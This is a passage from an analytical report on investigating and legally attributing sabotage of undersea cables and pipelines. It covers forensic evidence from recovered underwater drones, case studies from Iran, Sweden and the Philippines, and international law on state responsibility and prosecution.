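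Investigators should use the ROV last because it disturbs the site most. Its thrusters can blow away a shallow track in soft mud, so the pilot should film from above before approaching the cable. Investigators also need to record the position of every fragment before lifting it. A cable that still lies along its charted route with a short gap was probably cut in place, but if tens of metres of it have moved sideways into a curve, something heavy pulled it.

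Gas escaping from a pipeline can damage the evidence more than any sea current. It can scour away a crater and scatter fragments, and it keeps ships at a distance until the pressure drops.

### Torn, cut or blown apart

An anchor usually breaks a cable by pulling it. Steel wire stretches before it fails, so each wire narrows to a neck near the break. The wires break at slightly different places, which leaves a ragged end. The plastic sheath stretches too, and the anchor may leave scrapes and flecks of paint or rust. A blade or a powered disc cuts the wires in nearly the same plane and leaves fine parallel scratches across their faces.

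Breaking even a thin deep-sea cable takes a pull of several tonnes, while a small UUV can pull with a force of only a few kilograms, or perhaps tens of kilograms. A torn end therefore suggests a ship, and an attacker with only a small UUV would find it hard to fake that damage.

Repair crews often cut a damaged cable before lifting it, so a clean cut may come from the repair rather than the original damage. These cuts can be close to the original break, so a laboratory that receives cleanly cut ends needs a record of where each one came from.

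An anchor leaves a dent and a long gouge in a pipeline, scrapes off the concrete coating and may push the whole pipe sideways before the pipe cracks. An explosive charge on the outside drives the wall inwards at that spot and throws out fragments. A metallurgist may also see narrow bands inside the steel's grains under a microscope, which a shock wave can produce but slow bending usually does not. But escaping gas can then tear the pipe further and fold its edges outwards, so the best samples may be fragments that the blast threw clear at the start.

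### Explosive residue and the custody record

Explosive residue can confirm a blast and narrow down the type of bomb. The Swedish Security Service's *The perpetrators behind the Nord Stream sabotage remain unknown* (April 2023) described residue on several "foreign objects" from the seabed, presumably things that were not part of the pipelines. The agency still could not name anyone responsible.

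A laboratory also has to rule out innocent sources of explosive residue. The Baltic contains a great deal of ammunition from both world wars, and some of it leaks explosives into the mud. Navy divers routinely handle explosives and could carry traces to the site. Investigators can check for both by taking control samples from undisturbed seabed some distance away and from their own ship, gloves and containers. If the controls are clean and the pipe fragment isn't, contamination becomes an unlikely explanation. Early sampling helps because seawater gradually removes residue from exposed surfaces, though traces may last longer in folds and cracks.

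A court will want to know where each object has been. The custody record starts with a photograph of the object on the seabed, its position and the time. It then lists everyone who has held the object, the number on its sealed container and every test that consumed part of it. DW reported that Sweden promised its Nord Stream evidence to Germany, so a judge in Hamburg may have to trace a fragment's custody from a Swedish ship to a German laboratory.

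For digital evidence, investigators use a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the entire contents of a memory chip. Changing a single character in the data produces a different code. If investigators publish the hash on the day they copy the chip, other experts can later confirm that nobody has altered the copy since. The hash can't show what happened to the chip before that day.

### Taking a vehicle apart

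A recovered vehicle may carry explosives, and its lithium batteries can catch fire after seawater gets in, so bomb-disposal specialists should examine it first. Investigators then have to decide whether to disconnect the battery, which wipes any memory that needs electricity, or leave it connected, which gives the software time to erase everything.

| Evidence | Whom it is most likely to identify | How an attacker could erase or plant it |
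|---|---|---|
| Hull shape and fittings | The maker | Copy another country's design, or buy the real thing |
| Serial numbers | The first buyer, if the maker opens its sales records | File them off, or fit plates from another vehicle |
| Chips and sensors | Suppliers of parts, and sometimes the maker | Grind off the markings, or choose foreign parts |
| Batteries | The maker; the remaining charge also suggests how far the vehicle came | Use common cells |
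| Software | The maker, and the operator if it has made changes | Encrypt or erase it, or add comments in a foreign language |
| SIM card or satellite terminal | The account holder, who may be the operator or a front company | Remove it, or register it under a false name |
| Stored maps and mission logs | The operator, through the launch position and earlier missions | Erase or encrypt them, or write a false log |

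The mission log is the most valuable of these, because it may contain the time and place of the launch. Investigators could then look up which ships were there at the time, instead of searching the thousands of square kilometres within a long-range AUV's reach. Logs of earlier missions may be just as useful, because they may show where the vehicle was tested. A series of short trips outside one naval base would strongly suggest that the navy there had operated it.

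A competent attacker would erase the log or program the vehicle to keep only the data it needs to steer. Planting a convincing false log is difficult because the recorded distance has to match the charge left in the batteries, and the dates have to match the growth of barnacles and algae on the hull. If the vehicle measures temperature and salinity, oceanographers can check whether those readings match the sea along the supposed route. A serial plate is far easier to swap, so investigators should trust it less than the log.

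Outsiders often have only a photograph to examine, and photographs have misled people before. The Swedish Armed Forces' *We are absolutely sure of our conclusion* (2015) describes the analysis of a picture taken on 31 October 2014 that seemed to show a submarine but actually showed a civilian work boat. Analysts used reference lines to place the object within an area about 700 metres by 100, then compared that area with the AIS trails of three vessels nearby.

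### The Dive-LD that Iran captured

On 8 September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had captured an American underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian state media called it a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre AUV made by Anduril. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) gives the Dive-LD's price as about $2.5 million and its endurance as up to ten days.

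The same day, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton compared Iran's photograph with the American design in *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* (Sutton, 2026). He matched the nose cone, a seam in the hull, the holes that let water in and out, a short transparent mast and the X-shaped rudders. These details are better evidence than the general outline, since many AUVs are shaped roughly like a fat torpedo. Sutton could not tell what payload the vehicle carried.

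The United States confirmed only part of Iran's account. A Pentagon spokesperson said that an underwater drone had "malfunctioned more than a day ago" while surveying, and that it was an older model with no sensitive data. Ali and Brock note that the statement did not address Iran's claim to have captured it, and Shrivastav (2026), in *US Responds To Iran's Claim Of Seizing Underwater Drone*, adds that the Pentagon did not confirm it was the vehicle Iran claimed to have seized. Naval Today's *Iran captured a Dive-LD* (2026) cites news reports that a US Central Command spokesman called it an older Dive-LD that was "dead in the water". There is little doubt that the drone was American, but nobody outside the two governments knows whether Iran intercepted a working vehicle or picked up a broken one.

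Even if the US government had said nothing, the maker could have been identified from the photograph. The US Navy would have been by far the most likely owner, because it was known to operate the model and was active in the area. But Anduril also offers the Dive-LD for commercial work, including cable and pipeline inspection, so a survey company could in principle own one. A serial number might identify the owner, but only together with Anduril's sales records, which Iran has no power to demand. Anduril did not answer Reuters' questions either.

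Investigators could have learned even less about the vehicle's task from the photograph. Sutton suggests surveillance or mine hunting, and adds that the vehicle could conceivably be armed. If a nearby cable had failed that week, investigators would have needed the payload and the mission log, and Iran had both. Few governments would have accepted a log from Iran, which was at war with the accused, unless Iran had let neutral experts copy the vehicle's memory at the start.

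The admission also did the United States fairly little harm. Nobody had claimed that the drone had damaged anything, and the Pentagon could use its statement to play down the loss. A government whose vehicle had just cut a cable would have much more reason to stay silent.

### The REMUS 600 claim

Iran made a similar claim later that month, and this time the United States denied it. Euronews' *IRGC claims, US denies seizure of underwater US drone in Hormuz* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards identified the vehicle as a REMUS 600 and gave it to military experts "to retrieve its data". US Central Command replied that it had "positive control of all of our operational drone assets" (Stephen N R, *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure*, 2026). The word "operational" may exclude a vehicle that has broken down or that the navy has written off.

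The Revolutionary Guards repeated the claim but called the vehicle a Mk 18 Kingfish. Both labels could be correct, because the Kingfish is a US Navy mine-hunting system that uses the REMUS 600. If markings on the hull supported the new label, they would link the vehicle to the navy much more directly than the REMUS name does, since the REMUS family began as equipment for oceanographers.

A picture of a REMUS in Iranian hands would not show when or where Iran got it. Iran's Houthi allies captured one off Yemen in 2018. The claim may still be true, but without a serial number, a datable log or an American admission, outsiders have to choose which of two governments at war to believe.

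### The SeaFox beside Nord Stream

On 6 November 2015, a routine survey found an explosive-carrying vehicle next to the Nord Stream 1 pipeline, in Sweden's EEZ about 120 kilometres from the island of Gotland. The vehicle belonged to Sweden, but Pipeline Journal's *Explosive-Laden Drone Found Near Nord Stream Pipeline* quotes a Swedish military spokesman who could not yet give its nationality because many countries use similar vehicles.

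Eleven days after the discovery, the Swedish Armed Forces announced that the vehicle was theirs. *What Do We Know About the Drone ‘SEAFOX’*, an article by the Georgian fact-checking site Myth Detector, summarises their statement. The vehicle was a SeaFox, an ROV for destroying mines, which the navy had lost during an exercise in spring 2014 when its control cable broke. The explanation is believable, partly because it was mildly embarrassing for Sweden.

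The Polish fact-checking site FakeNews.pl puts the SeaFox's charge at 1.5 kilograms. The German court's estimate for the smallest of the 2022 bombs is about nine times that weight.

Sweden could solve the case because it knew it had lost a SeaFox. Eleven navies use this German-made model, according to FakeNews.pl. If one of the others had lost the vehicle and kept quiet, Swedish investigators would have known the maker within days but might never have found the owner.

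The Swedish military destroyed the device, which was reasonable for an explosive next to a gas pipeline but left nothing for others to examine. In October 2022, two weeks after the Nord Stream explosions, a spokesman for the Russian gas company Gazprom said on state television that the SeaFox had belonged to NATO. Sweden was not a NATO member in 2015, so a serial number that outsiders could match to Swedish purchase records would refute the claim more firmly than a press release.

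### Gliders off the Philippines and Indonesia

The Philippine Navy has published unusually detailed results from recovered vehicles. Fishermen and others found five underwater drones in Philippine waters between July 2022 and December 2024, and the navy presented its findings on three of them in April 2025. Nepomuceno (2025), in *Drones found in PH waters 2022-2024 possibly from China*, lists a satellite transceiver from a Beijing company that works for the defence industry, a China Telecom SIM card and a battery pack marked with a Chinese electronics company's name. Somebody had removed the markings from some of the chips.

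Jonathan Malaya of the National Security Council said the examination had "conclusively" shown that the drones were of Chinese origin. The navy's spokesman, Roy Vincent Trinidad, addressed the separate question of who had deployed them. He put the likelihood that it was the Chinese Communist Party at 55 to 80%, because some of the parts had no Chinese markings and were available commercially.

The SIM card suggests a link to China but does not establish that the operator was Chinese. Its last contact was in mainland China, and Trinidad said the card held no other information, according to *Tests show underwater drones found in PH likely from China* (Corrales, 2025). A phone card works only near a mast, so the contact could date from a factory test before a sale. *Philippine Fishermen Catch Another Underwater Spy Drone* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes one vehicle as having a history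 of encrypted communications with mainland China. That would be much stronger evidence, but if it refers to the same card, Trinidad's account supports only a last contact there.

Some clues are much stronger evidence of who sent a vehicle than others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose investigators start with a 50% probability that China sent the vehicle. If 90% of China's vehicles contain a Chinese battery, and 45% of other vehicles do, finding one raises the probability only to 67%. If 60% of China's vehicles contain a Chinese SIM card, and only 3% of others do, finding one raises it to 95%. But if 30% of other vehicles might contain such a card because somebody wants to frame China, finding one raises the probability only to 67%, the same as finding the battery.

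The missing markings are suspicious, but Trinidad allowed that they might be missing either to hide the source or to prevent others from copying the design. The recovered data covered depth, temperature, salinity and how sound travels through the water. Submarine crews and oceanographers both want this information.

One vehicle was too damaged to yield any data. CBS News' *Suspected Chinese underwater spy drone found by fishermen* reported that fishermen found another, a yellow glider marked "HY-119", floating about six miles off Masbate province. The navy expected to need six to eight weeks to analyse it, according to the Inquirer's *Suspected Chinese drone ‘non-operational’ when recovered* (2025). The analysis was still going on fifteen weeks after the discovery.

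The Maritime Executive notes that finds in the Philippines, and in Indonesian waters such as the Java and Flores seas, have mostly been outside commercial shipping lanes, in areas useful to submarines. This suggests a military purpose, but a glider that has stopped working can drift far from where it was operating. A steady current of half a knot would carry it about 22 kilometres a day, or over 300 in two weeks. The HY-119 was not working when the fishermen found it, and The War Zone reports in *Chinese Underwater Sea Glider Drone Caught By Fisherman In The Philippines* that it is unknown whether it had drifted in from elsewhere. Corrosion and marine growth can help to estimate how long a vehicle has been in the water, and oceanographers can then use data on currents to trace its drift back and narrow down where it started.

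In September 2025, fishermen near Palawan brought in a 12-foot vehicle with a Chinese label reading "seawater salinity sensor" and a legible serial number. Investigators could use the number to trace the sensor's maker and perhaps its buyer, if Chinese companies answered questions. A research vehicle would be at least as likely as a spy drone to carry a legible serial number.

### From the maker to the user

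Tracing a part means asking a series of companies for their records. The manufacturer looks up a serial number and names a distributor, the distributor names a customer, and so on until somebody has no record or refuses to answer. UN experts and Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, have used this method on Houthi drones and missiles. It works best on expensive parts with individual serial numbers. For a common chip, the manufacturer may know only the batch and the wholesaler that bought thousands of the same chip.

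A satellite transceiver can make a vehicle's operator quicker to trace, because the network has to identify the device to deliver and charge for its messages. The one in the Philippine drone used Iridium, an American network. Iridium's records might show an account holder and when the vehicle last reported, though a careful operator would have opened the account through a front company. Trinidad did not mention an account holder.

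Off-the-shelf parts also make it harder to infer who built a vehicle, because a builder in almost any country can buy Chinese batteries, American chips and a German sonar. Complete vehicles are exported too, so the country of manufacture may not be the user's, and a vehicle that has been resold or stolen may have a user unknown to its maker. Compulsory markings would help investigators trace vehicles faster, but mainly those whose owners follow the rules.

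Seizing a vehicle on its way to the user can give investigators a boat, a route and a crew to question, which a wreck beside a cable cannot. Sutton writes that Iran has supplied at least two types of underwater drone to the Houthis, and that seized arms shipments show how the designs have developed. A seizure still wouldn't establish who launched a particular vehicle. If one of these types damaged a Red Sea cable, investigators could trace its parts to an Iranian workshop, but the Houthis might have chosen the target themselves. Iran could also have used the same model itself and let the Houthis take the blame.

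Captured vehicles make attribution harder. Sutton thinks Iran may learn from the Dive-LD or share it with Russia or China. If any of these countries builds a copy, a photograph of a Dive-LD hull beside a broken cable will be weaker evidence against the United States than it would have been before September 2026.

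## State responsibility, the legal status of vehicles and the power to prosecute

Suppose investigators recover an AUV beside a broken cable, and the maker's records show that a foreign navy bought it. To hold the foreign state responsible, the victim's lawyers must still show that the attack counts as that state's act under international law and broke a duty owed to the victim. To imprison someone, prosecutors need a court with the power to try that person. Many of the rules on both questions date from when every ship had people aboard.

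### When an act counts as a state's own

Lawyers usually start from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts apply most of them as customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider themselves bound, although the articles are not a treaty. Article 4 makes a state responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its navy and intelligence services, and Article 7 extends this to conduct that exceeds their orders. If a GUGI crew sent an AUV to cut a cable, Russia would be responsible even if no one in the Kremlin had approved it.

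Under Article 8, an act by people outside the government is the state's own if they acted on its instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, so if the state sent a hired crew a message telling them to launch a vehicle at a certain cable, the attack would be attributed to the state, however loosely it supervised them afterwards. This rule would apply if Russia recruited foreigners on civilian boats, as Danylyuk expects.

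A state can also adopt an act as its own afterwards. In November 1979, militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, did not attribute the initial assault to Iran. But it held that the militants became agents of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed the occupation and the authorities had continued it. Article 11 follows the same idea and requires the state to acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own. A minister's praise for a group that cut a cable would not alone meet this requirement.

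None of the articles mentions software, and they probably don't need to. In this context an AUV is equipment, like a torpedo, and the relevant conduct is that of the people who programmed it, launched it or ordered the mission. Autonomy makes those people harder to find, but once investigators have found them, it doesn't affect whether their conduct is attributable to their government.

### Effective control and a pipeline in Nicaragua

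The leading case on proxies is the ICJ's 1986 judgment on American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and armed them and helped choose their targets. The judges held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

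The same judgment covered two attacks, in September and October 1983, that blew up an underwater oil pipeline at Puerto Sandino. The judges found no proof that American military personnel had taken a direct part. They still held the United States responsible, because American intelligence had paid the attackers, who were Latin Americans, and American agents had taken part in planning, directing and supporting the operations.

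Whether a cable attack can be attributed to a state therefore depends largely on whether the state hired people for one job or armed a movement with its own aims. If the Houthis chose a cable and attacked it with an underwater drone supplied by Iran, Iran's legal position would be similar to that of the United States when it armed the contras. Iran might have broken the law by supplying the weapon, as the ICJ held that the United States had, but cutting the cable would not be Iran's act.

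If a vehicle were so complicated that a group could not plan a mission without the supplier's technicians, the victim could argue that the supplier controlled the operation. But the victim would need evidence that the technicians took part in the particular attack, because the ICJ has not relaxed its "effective control" test. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the court declined to replace it with "overall control", a looser test that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used.

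### Corfu Channel: what Albania must have known

Sea mines are the closest thing to armed UUVs in the ICJ's cases, because they do their damage after whoever laid them has left.

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It suspected Yugoslav ships, but the International Court of Justice found the evidence too weak. In 1949 the court still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

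The judges refused to presume this knowledge just because the mines were in Albanian waters. But they recognised that a victim can rarely collect direct proof inside another state's territory, so they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania kept a close watch on the channel, and the minelayers would have had to work a few hundred metres from the shore. The court sent naval experts to the site, and they concluded that lookouts would have noticed the minelayers.

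This reasoning is weaker for a submerged AUV, which a lookout cannot see, so a government could truthfully say that it had noticed nothing. The inference that the state knew would be much stronger if the vehicle were as large as the American Orca and had left from a guarded naval harbour, or if the state's own seabed sensors lined the coast. As states install more of these sensors, they will find it harder to claim ignorance of what passes over them.

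Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence before somebody removed them. The ICJ held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but still relied on what the sweep had found. Similarly, if Finnish investigators had followed the Fitburg's drag mark into Russian waters without Russia's consent, Finland would have broken the law, although a court might still have considered the evidence.

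### Oil Platforms: mines with serial numbers

In the second mine case, the United States relied on evidence that looked stronger than the evidence in the first, but it was less successful. On 14 April 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine in the Persian Gulf. Four days later, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms and described this as self-defence. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ, which ruled in 2003.

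The United States had found other mines moored in the same area. Their serial numbers matched the series aboard the Iran Ajr, an Iranian vessel that American forces had caught with mines in 1987. The judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Both sides in the war were laying mines, so proof that Iran had laid other mines did not show that it had laid this one.

The two cases differ mainly in what the accusing state had to prove. Britain needed to show only that Albania knew of the danger, in a narrow channel that Albania controlled. The United States, which was trying to justify having used force, needed to show that Iran had laid one particular mine, in open water with another suspect nearby. Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised the court in a separate opinion for never saying exactly how certain it had to be.

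A serial number on a UUV would present the same difficulty. A mission log that led back to a naval base would be much stronger evidence, because it would be proof about the particular vehicle and voyage, the kind of specific proof the United States lacked.

### When the owner blames the software

A state could admit that it owned the vehicle but say that the software malfunctioned. This would concede attribution, because the state's navy deployed the vehicle. The dispute would then be about whether the state broke a duty.

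The 2001 articles do not generally require intent, so whether it matters depends on the duty in question. Under UNCLOS, states using the high seas or another state's EEZ must have due regard for the rights of others, which include laying and operating cables. A navy could break this duty through carelessness, for instance by operating a poorly tested AUV close to a known cable. If it had tested the vehicle properly and an unforeseeable fault occurred, it would have a fairly good defence.

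It might also plead *force majeure*, which Article 23 limits to an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes compliance materially impossible. The state cannot use this defence if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A bug in a navy's own software will rarely qualify. Hacking by an outsider might be a better excuse, although the owner would have to prove it.

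Physical evidence can make a claim of malfunction more or less believable. A small AUV is too weak to break a cable by hitting it accidentally, so the claim is plausible only for a large vehicle or one carrying a cutter or an explosive charge. If the vehicle carried a cutter or charge, its owner has to explain why it had that equipment near a cable. A mine-clearing vehicle like the Swedish SeaFox would at least have a legitimate reason to carry explosives.

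An owner that truthfully blames a malfunction can support its claim by reporting the loss at once and letting neutral engineers examine the code, the log and an identical vehicle. If the log shows three regular passes along the cable before the cut, a malfunction is an unlikely explanation. A navy may have good military reasons for refusing to open its software, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the navy's explanation.

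In October 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near Sweden's Karlskrona naval base, and Moscow blamed a navigation failure. Swedish officers questioned the captain, examined the navigation equipment and rejected the explanation, mainly because the boat had come through narrow, rocky waters that it could hardly have passed by luck. Investigators who recovered an AUV would have less evidence, because they could examine the equipment and perhaps the log but would have no captain to question.

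Admitting an error can still benefit the vehicle's owner. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States said that its planners had mistaken the building's location. China did not accept this explanation. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and $28 million for the building, and the dispute ended without a finding that the United States had meant to hit an embassy.

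### Self-defence, countermeasures and compensation

Intent matters most if the victim wants to respond with force. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, a term the ICJ limited to the gravest uses of force in the Nicaragua case. In Oil Platforms, the judges also looked for evidence that Iran had aimed its mines specifically at the United States. They accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence. Cutting a data cable and slowing internet traffic for a week almost certainly would not justify it. Destroying a country's main gas supply in winter might, but the victim would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

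A state can take countermeasures without having suffered an armed attack. For example, it might suspend its duties under a trade agreement to make the wrongdoer stop or pay compensation. Countermeasures must not involve force and must be proportionate to the injury. The victim normally has to call on the other state to comply first and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The victim also acts at its own risk, because countermeasures against a state that was not responsible are unlawful.

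To obtain compensation, the victim must show that the act is attributable to a state, that the state breached a duty and that the breach caused a loss. Deliberate wrongdoing is not a separate condition, so a state that blames a malfunction might avoid retaliation but still have to pay for repairs. Collecting compensation can take decades. In 1949 the ICJ awarded Britain £843,947 for the Corfu Channel explosions, but Britain and Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

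The ICJ could not hear many of these claims, because it has jurisdiction only if both states have accepted it. UNCLOS has its own compulsory dispute procedures, but states can exclude military activities from them, and both Russia and China have done so. A navy that called its UUV's voyage a military activity might keep the case out of court, but it would also confirm that the vehicle was military.

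### A ship, a warship or a weapon?

States and lawyers disagree about what a UUV is. The answer affects whether others may seize it and where it may go.

UNCLOS does not define a ship. *From technology to law*, an article about armed sea drones, finds that scholars generally agree a craft can be a ship with nobody aboard. It is harder for an uncrewed craft to qualify as a warship, because Article 29 requires a warship to belong to a state's armed forces, carry that state's marks, be under the command of a commissioned officer and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

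The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations takes the broad view that neither a warship's commander nor its crew has to be aboard. The 2025 Newport Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare, agrees that warships may be autonomous or remotely operated, but it classifies the explosive, expendable drones of the Black Sea war as weapons. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 does not mention expendability, and that the manual does not explain whether expendability is why it classifies the drones this way.

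The paper reads Article 29 as requiring people physically aboard, partly because the definition grew out of efforts to abolish privateering, in which private captains attacked ships under government licence. A disciplined crew distinguished a navy from these "licensed plunderers". The paper accepts that an officer ashore could command a remotely controlled drone, but a fully autonomous one would fail the command requirement too, because software cannot hold a commission.

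This strict reading fits the ordinary English meaning of "manned" and probably what the negotiators had in mind in 1982. But the French text of UNCLOS, which is equally authoritative, refers to a ship whose crew is subject to military discipline and does not say where the crew must be. The purpose of the rule also supports the American view, since sailors at a naval base are under at least as much discipline as sailors at sea. It is a stretch, however, to call the people who launch a vehicle its crew if it receives no commands after launch.

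Few governments have taken a clear position on the legal status of uncrewed vehicles. Australia classes its uncrewed systems as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine usually calls its Magura drones naval drones or weapons, and there is no public sign that it has registered them as ships. Until more states commit themselves, an owner can wait until after an incident to choose the label that suits it.

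| If the UUV is | Immunity from other states | Rights in a foreign territorial sea | If another state destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warship | Yes | Innocent passage, but on the surface with its flag showing | Could count as an armed attack on the owner |
| Another government ship on non-commercial service | Yes | The same | May be an unlawful use of force |
| A weapon | Not because of its category, though it may have some as state property | None | May be an unlawful use of force, but is not an armed attack in itself |
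| A ship that no state claims | None | None that any state could assert for it | No state has come forward to complain |

### Immunity, boarding and seizure

A state can claim immunity for a UUV without showing that it is a warship, because UNCLOS also gives immunity to other government ships on non-commercial service. When the Chinese navy picked up an American glider in December 2016, the Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back. China returned it within days, but doing so did not amount to accepting the legal argument.

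A state can claim immunity for a UUV only by acknowledging that it owns the vehicle. A state that wants to deny cutting a cable therefore gives up that protection and can't demand the vehicle's return. Investigators can take apart an unclaimed UUV with little risk of a complaint. If the owner comes forward, investigators may have to return the vehicle, but they will know which state owned it.

The vehicle's legal position also depends on where investigators find it. Article 20 of UNCLOS requires submarines and other underwater vehicles to surface and show their flag in a foreign territorial sea, so a submerged UUV there breaks the rule whatever its category. The coastal state may order a foreign warship to leave but may not seize it. In the EEZ, travelling submerged is legal. A government vehicle that is only lying beside a cable may have as much right to be there as the Yantar has to sit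 above one.

Article 110 lets a warship stop a foreign ship on the high seas or in an EEZ if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it has no nationality. Lott (2025), in *Conventional Jurisdictional Approaches to Protecting Submarine Cables and Pipelines*, notes that European states have recently used their powers against suspected stateless ships. An unmarked UUV fits this rule reasonably well if it counts as a ship, but if it is only an object, the finder does not need to rely on Article 110.

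A support vessel with a valid flag has much more protection. In August 2022, Equatorial Guinea intercepted a Marshall Islands ship in the EEZ of São Tomé and Príncipe and forced it to divert. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea unanimously held that this breached freedom of navigation and the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction, according to the Baltic Exchange, a London shipping organisation. A coastal state acting in its own EEZ after an attack on its own cable would have a better case, but a boarding based only on a suspicious sonar contact would be risky.

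The 1884 convention on submarine telegraph cables offers a limited way round this, because it lets a warship demand the papers of a ship that it suspects of breaking a cable. In February 1959, after breaks in several transatlantic cables off Newfoundland, American sailors used this power to board the Soviet trawler Novorossiisk. They could inspect the documents but had no right to arrest anyone. An AUV has no papers, and its support vessel would have to be close enough for a warship to suspect it.

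### Who may prosecute damage in an EEZ

UNCLOS gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over its ships on the high seas under Article 92, and Article 58 extends this to the EEZ. Article 113 requires each state to punish deliberate or negligent damage to cables and pipelines, but only when it is caused by the state's own ships or by people under its jurisdiction. States have not always taken this duty seriously. Finland's law implementing it, for example, provides only for a fine unless another law sets a heavier penalty.

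Article 97 adds a special rule for accidents. After a collision or other "incident of navigation", only the flag state or the accused person's own country may prosecute. The rule is a response to a case that began in 1926, when the French steamer Lotus sank a Turkish ship. An international court allowed Turkey to prosecute a French officer. Shipping states did not want officers to face trial in any country whose ship they hit, so they later reversed the result by treaty.

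In October 2025, the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case against the officers of the Eagle S, which had dragged its anchor across five cables. The court decided that this was an incident of navigation, so only the ship's flag state, the Cook Islands, or the officers' home countries, Georgia and India, could have tried them. Martin quotes Henrik Ringbom, a Finnish professor of maritime law, who thought that ships with an indifferent flag state could now keep breaking cables and that "no one can do anything about it".

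The Court of Appeal overturned the dismissal in August 2026. The CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, summarises the court's reasoning. The judges first found that the alleged crime took place partly in Finland, because its consequences occurred there. They relied on a 2020 arbitration over Italian marines on a tanker who shot two Indian fishermen, in which the arbitrators accepted that more than one state could have jurisdiction over the same act. On this view, Article 92 gave the Cook Islands jurisdiction without taking it away from Finland.

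Article 97 would still have blocked the case if the damage had been an incident of navigation. The judges held that "incident" implies something unintended, like a collision. The anchor's initial drop might have qualified, but the crew's conduct after its false answer did not. Since both countries then had jurisdiction, the court applied Article 59, which calls for a fair balance of interests in the EEZ, and favored Finland because it had suffered most of the harm.

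The drafting history counts somewhat against this reading, because in 1956 the International Law Commission gave damage to a submarine cable as an example of an incident of navigation. The Court of Appeal said that this changed nothing. Its result is defensible, since the commission could have been thinking of accidental damage, and it would be strange if a rule meant to protect officers after collisions also protected deliberate saboteurs. But another country's court could give the 1956 text more weight, and so could the Finnish Supreme Court. Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported in late October that the Supreme Court had received a request for leave to appeal.

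### The Fitburg court and effects in Finland

The Helsinki District Court took a similar approach in the Fitburg case in November 2026. Demokraatti reports that the court accepted jurisdiction because the crimes were intentional and their consequences occurred in Finland. The ship's anchor crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline, all of which ran between Finland and other countries.

This makes intent both part of the offence and the basis for Finland's jurisdiction. If a higher court decides that the captain and the bosun were careless but did not know about the anchor, the prosecution would probably fail on both the offence and jurisdiction, and only Russia, Azerbaijan or the flag state could try them for negligence. A court also has to form a view of the defendants' state of mind before it can be sure that it has jurisdiction.

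The countries that a cable serves have the power to prosecute an attack on it because they suffer the effects. Germany was similarly able to bring the Nord Stream case, although the bombs went off in other countries' EEZs. A country whose EEZ the cable crosses may lack this basis for prosecuting, since, as Lott points out, some cables pass through an EEZ only on their way between other states. Cables that link a coastal state's own wind farms or gas platforms to the shore get stronger protection because the state has exclusive jurisdiction over such installations.

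Lott also relies on the protective principle, under which a state may punish acts abroad that threaten its fundamental interests. If a patrol finds a UUV waiting beside a cable with an explosive charge, there is no damage yet and so no effect in the coastal state on which to base jurisdiction. The protective principle could still support a charge of attempted sabotage if the state has a law covering attempts outside the territorial sea.

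The power to apply a law is separate from the power to enforce it at sea. Finland got the Eagle S into its territorial sea by urging the crew to sail there. An AUV has no crew aboard to urge, and its support vessel may be hundreds of kilometres away. Nuotio told Demokraatti that national courts have seldom heard cases about broken cables and that the legal question is "very difficult" even for experts in international law.

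The legal status of UUVs also makes it uncertain who can prosecute. If a UUV is a ship, a state that blames faulty software could argue that the damage was an incident of navigation under Article 97, which would leave any prosecution to its own courts. If it is a weapon, neither Article 97 nor the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction under Article 92 applies. Classing UUVs as ships gives a state the fullest rights for them and the best protection against foreign prosecutors, which may be one reason for big navies to favour it.

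### Could sabotage count as piracy?

Some commentators want governments to treat cable sabotage as piracy. The appeal is that any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas or in an exclusive economic zone, whatever the ship's flag, and try the people aboard.

The definition of piracy in Article 101 of UNCLOS fits attacks on cables badly, because it covers violence for private ends by the crew or passengers of a private ship, normally against another ship. One branch of the definition does cover attacks on property "in a place outside the jurisdiction of any State", which could include a cable in the middle of the Atlantic. This is hard to apply to the Baltic, where the coastal states' EEZs cover all the water beyond their territorial seas.

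Piracy must be committed for private ends, which seems to rule out the attacks that worry governments most, those ordered by a state. But some lawyers think "private" means without a state's authority, and in 2013 an American appeals court applied the term to environmental activists who had attacked whaling ships for moral reasons. On that reading, if a state denied sending saboteurs, they could be treated as pirates, and the state could protect them only by admitting it had sent them.

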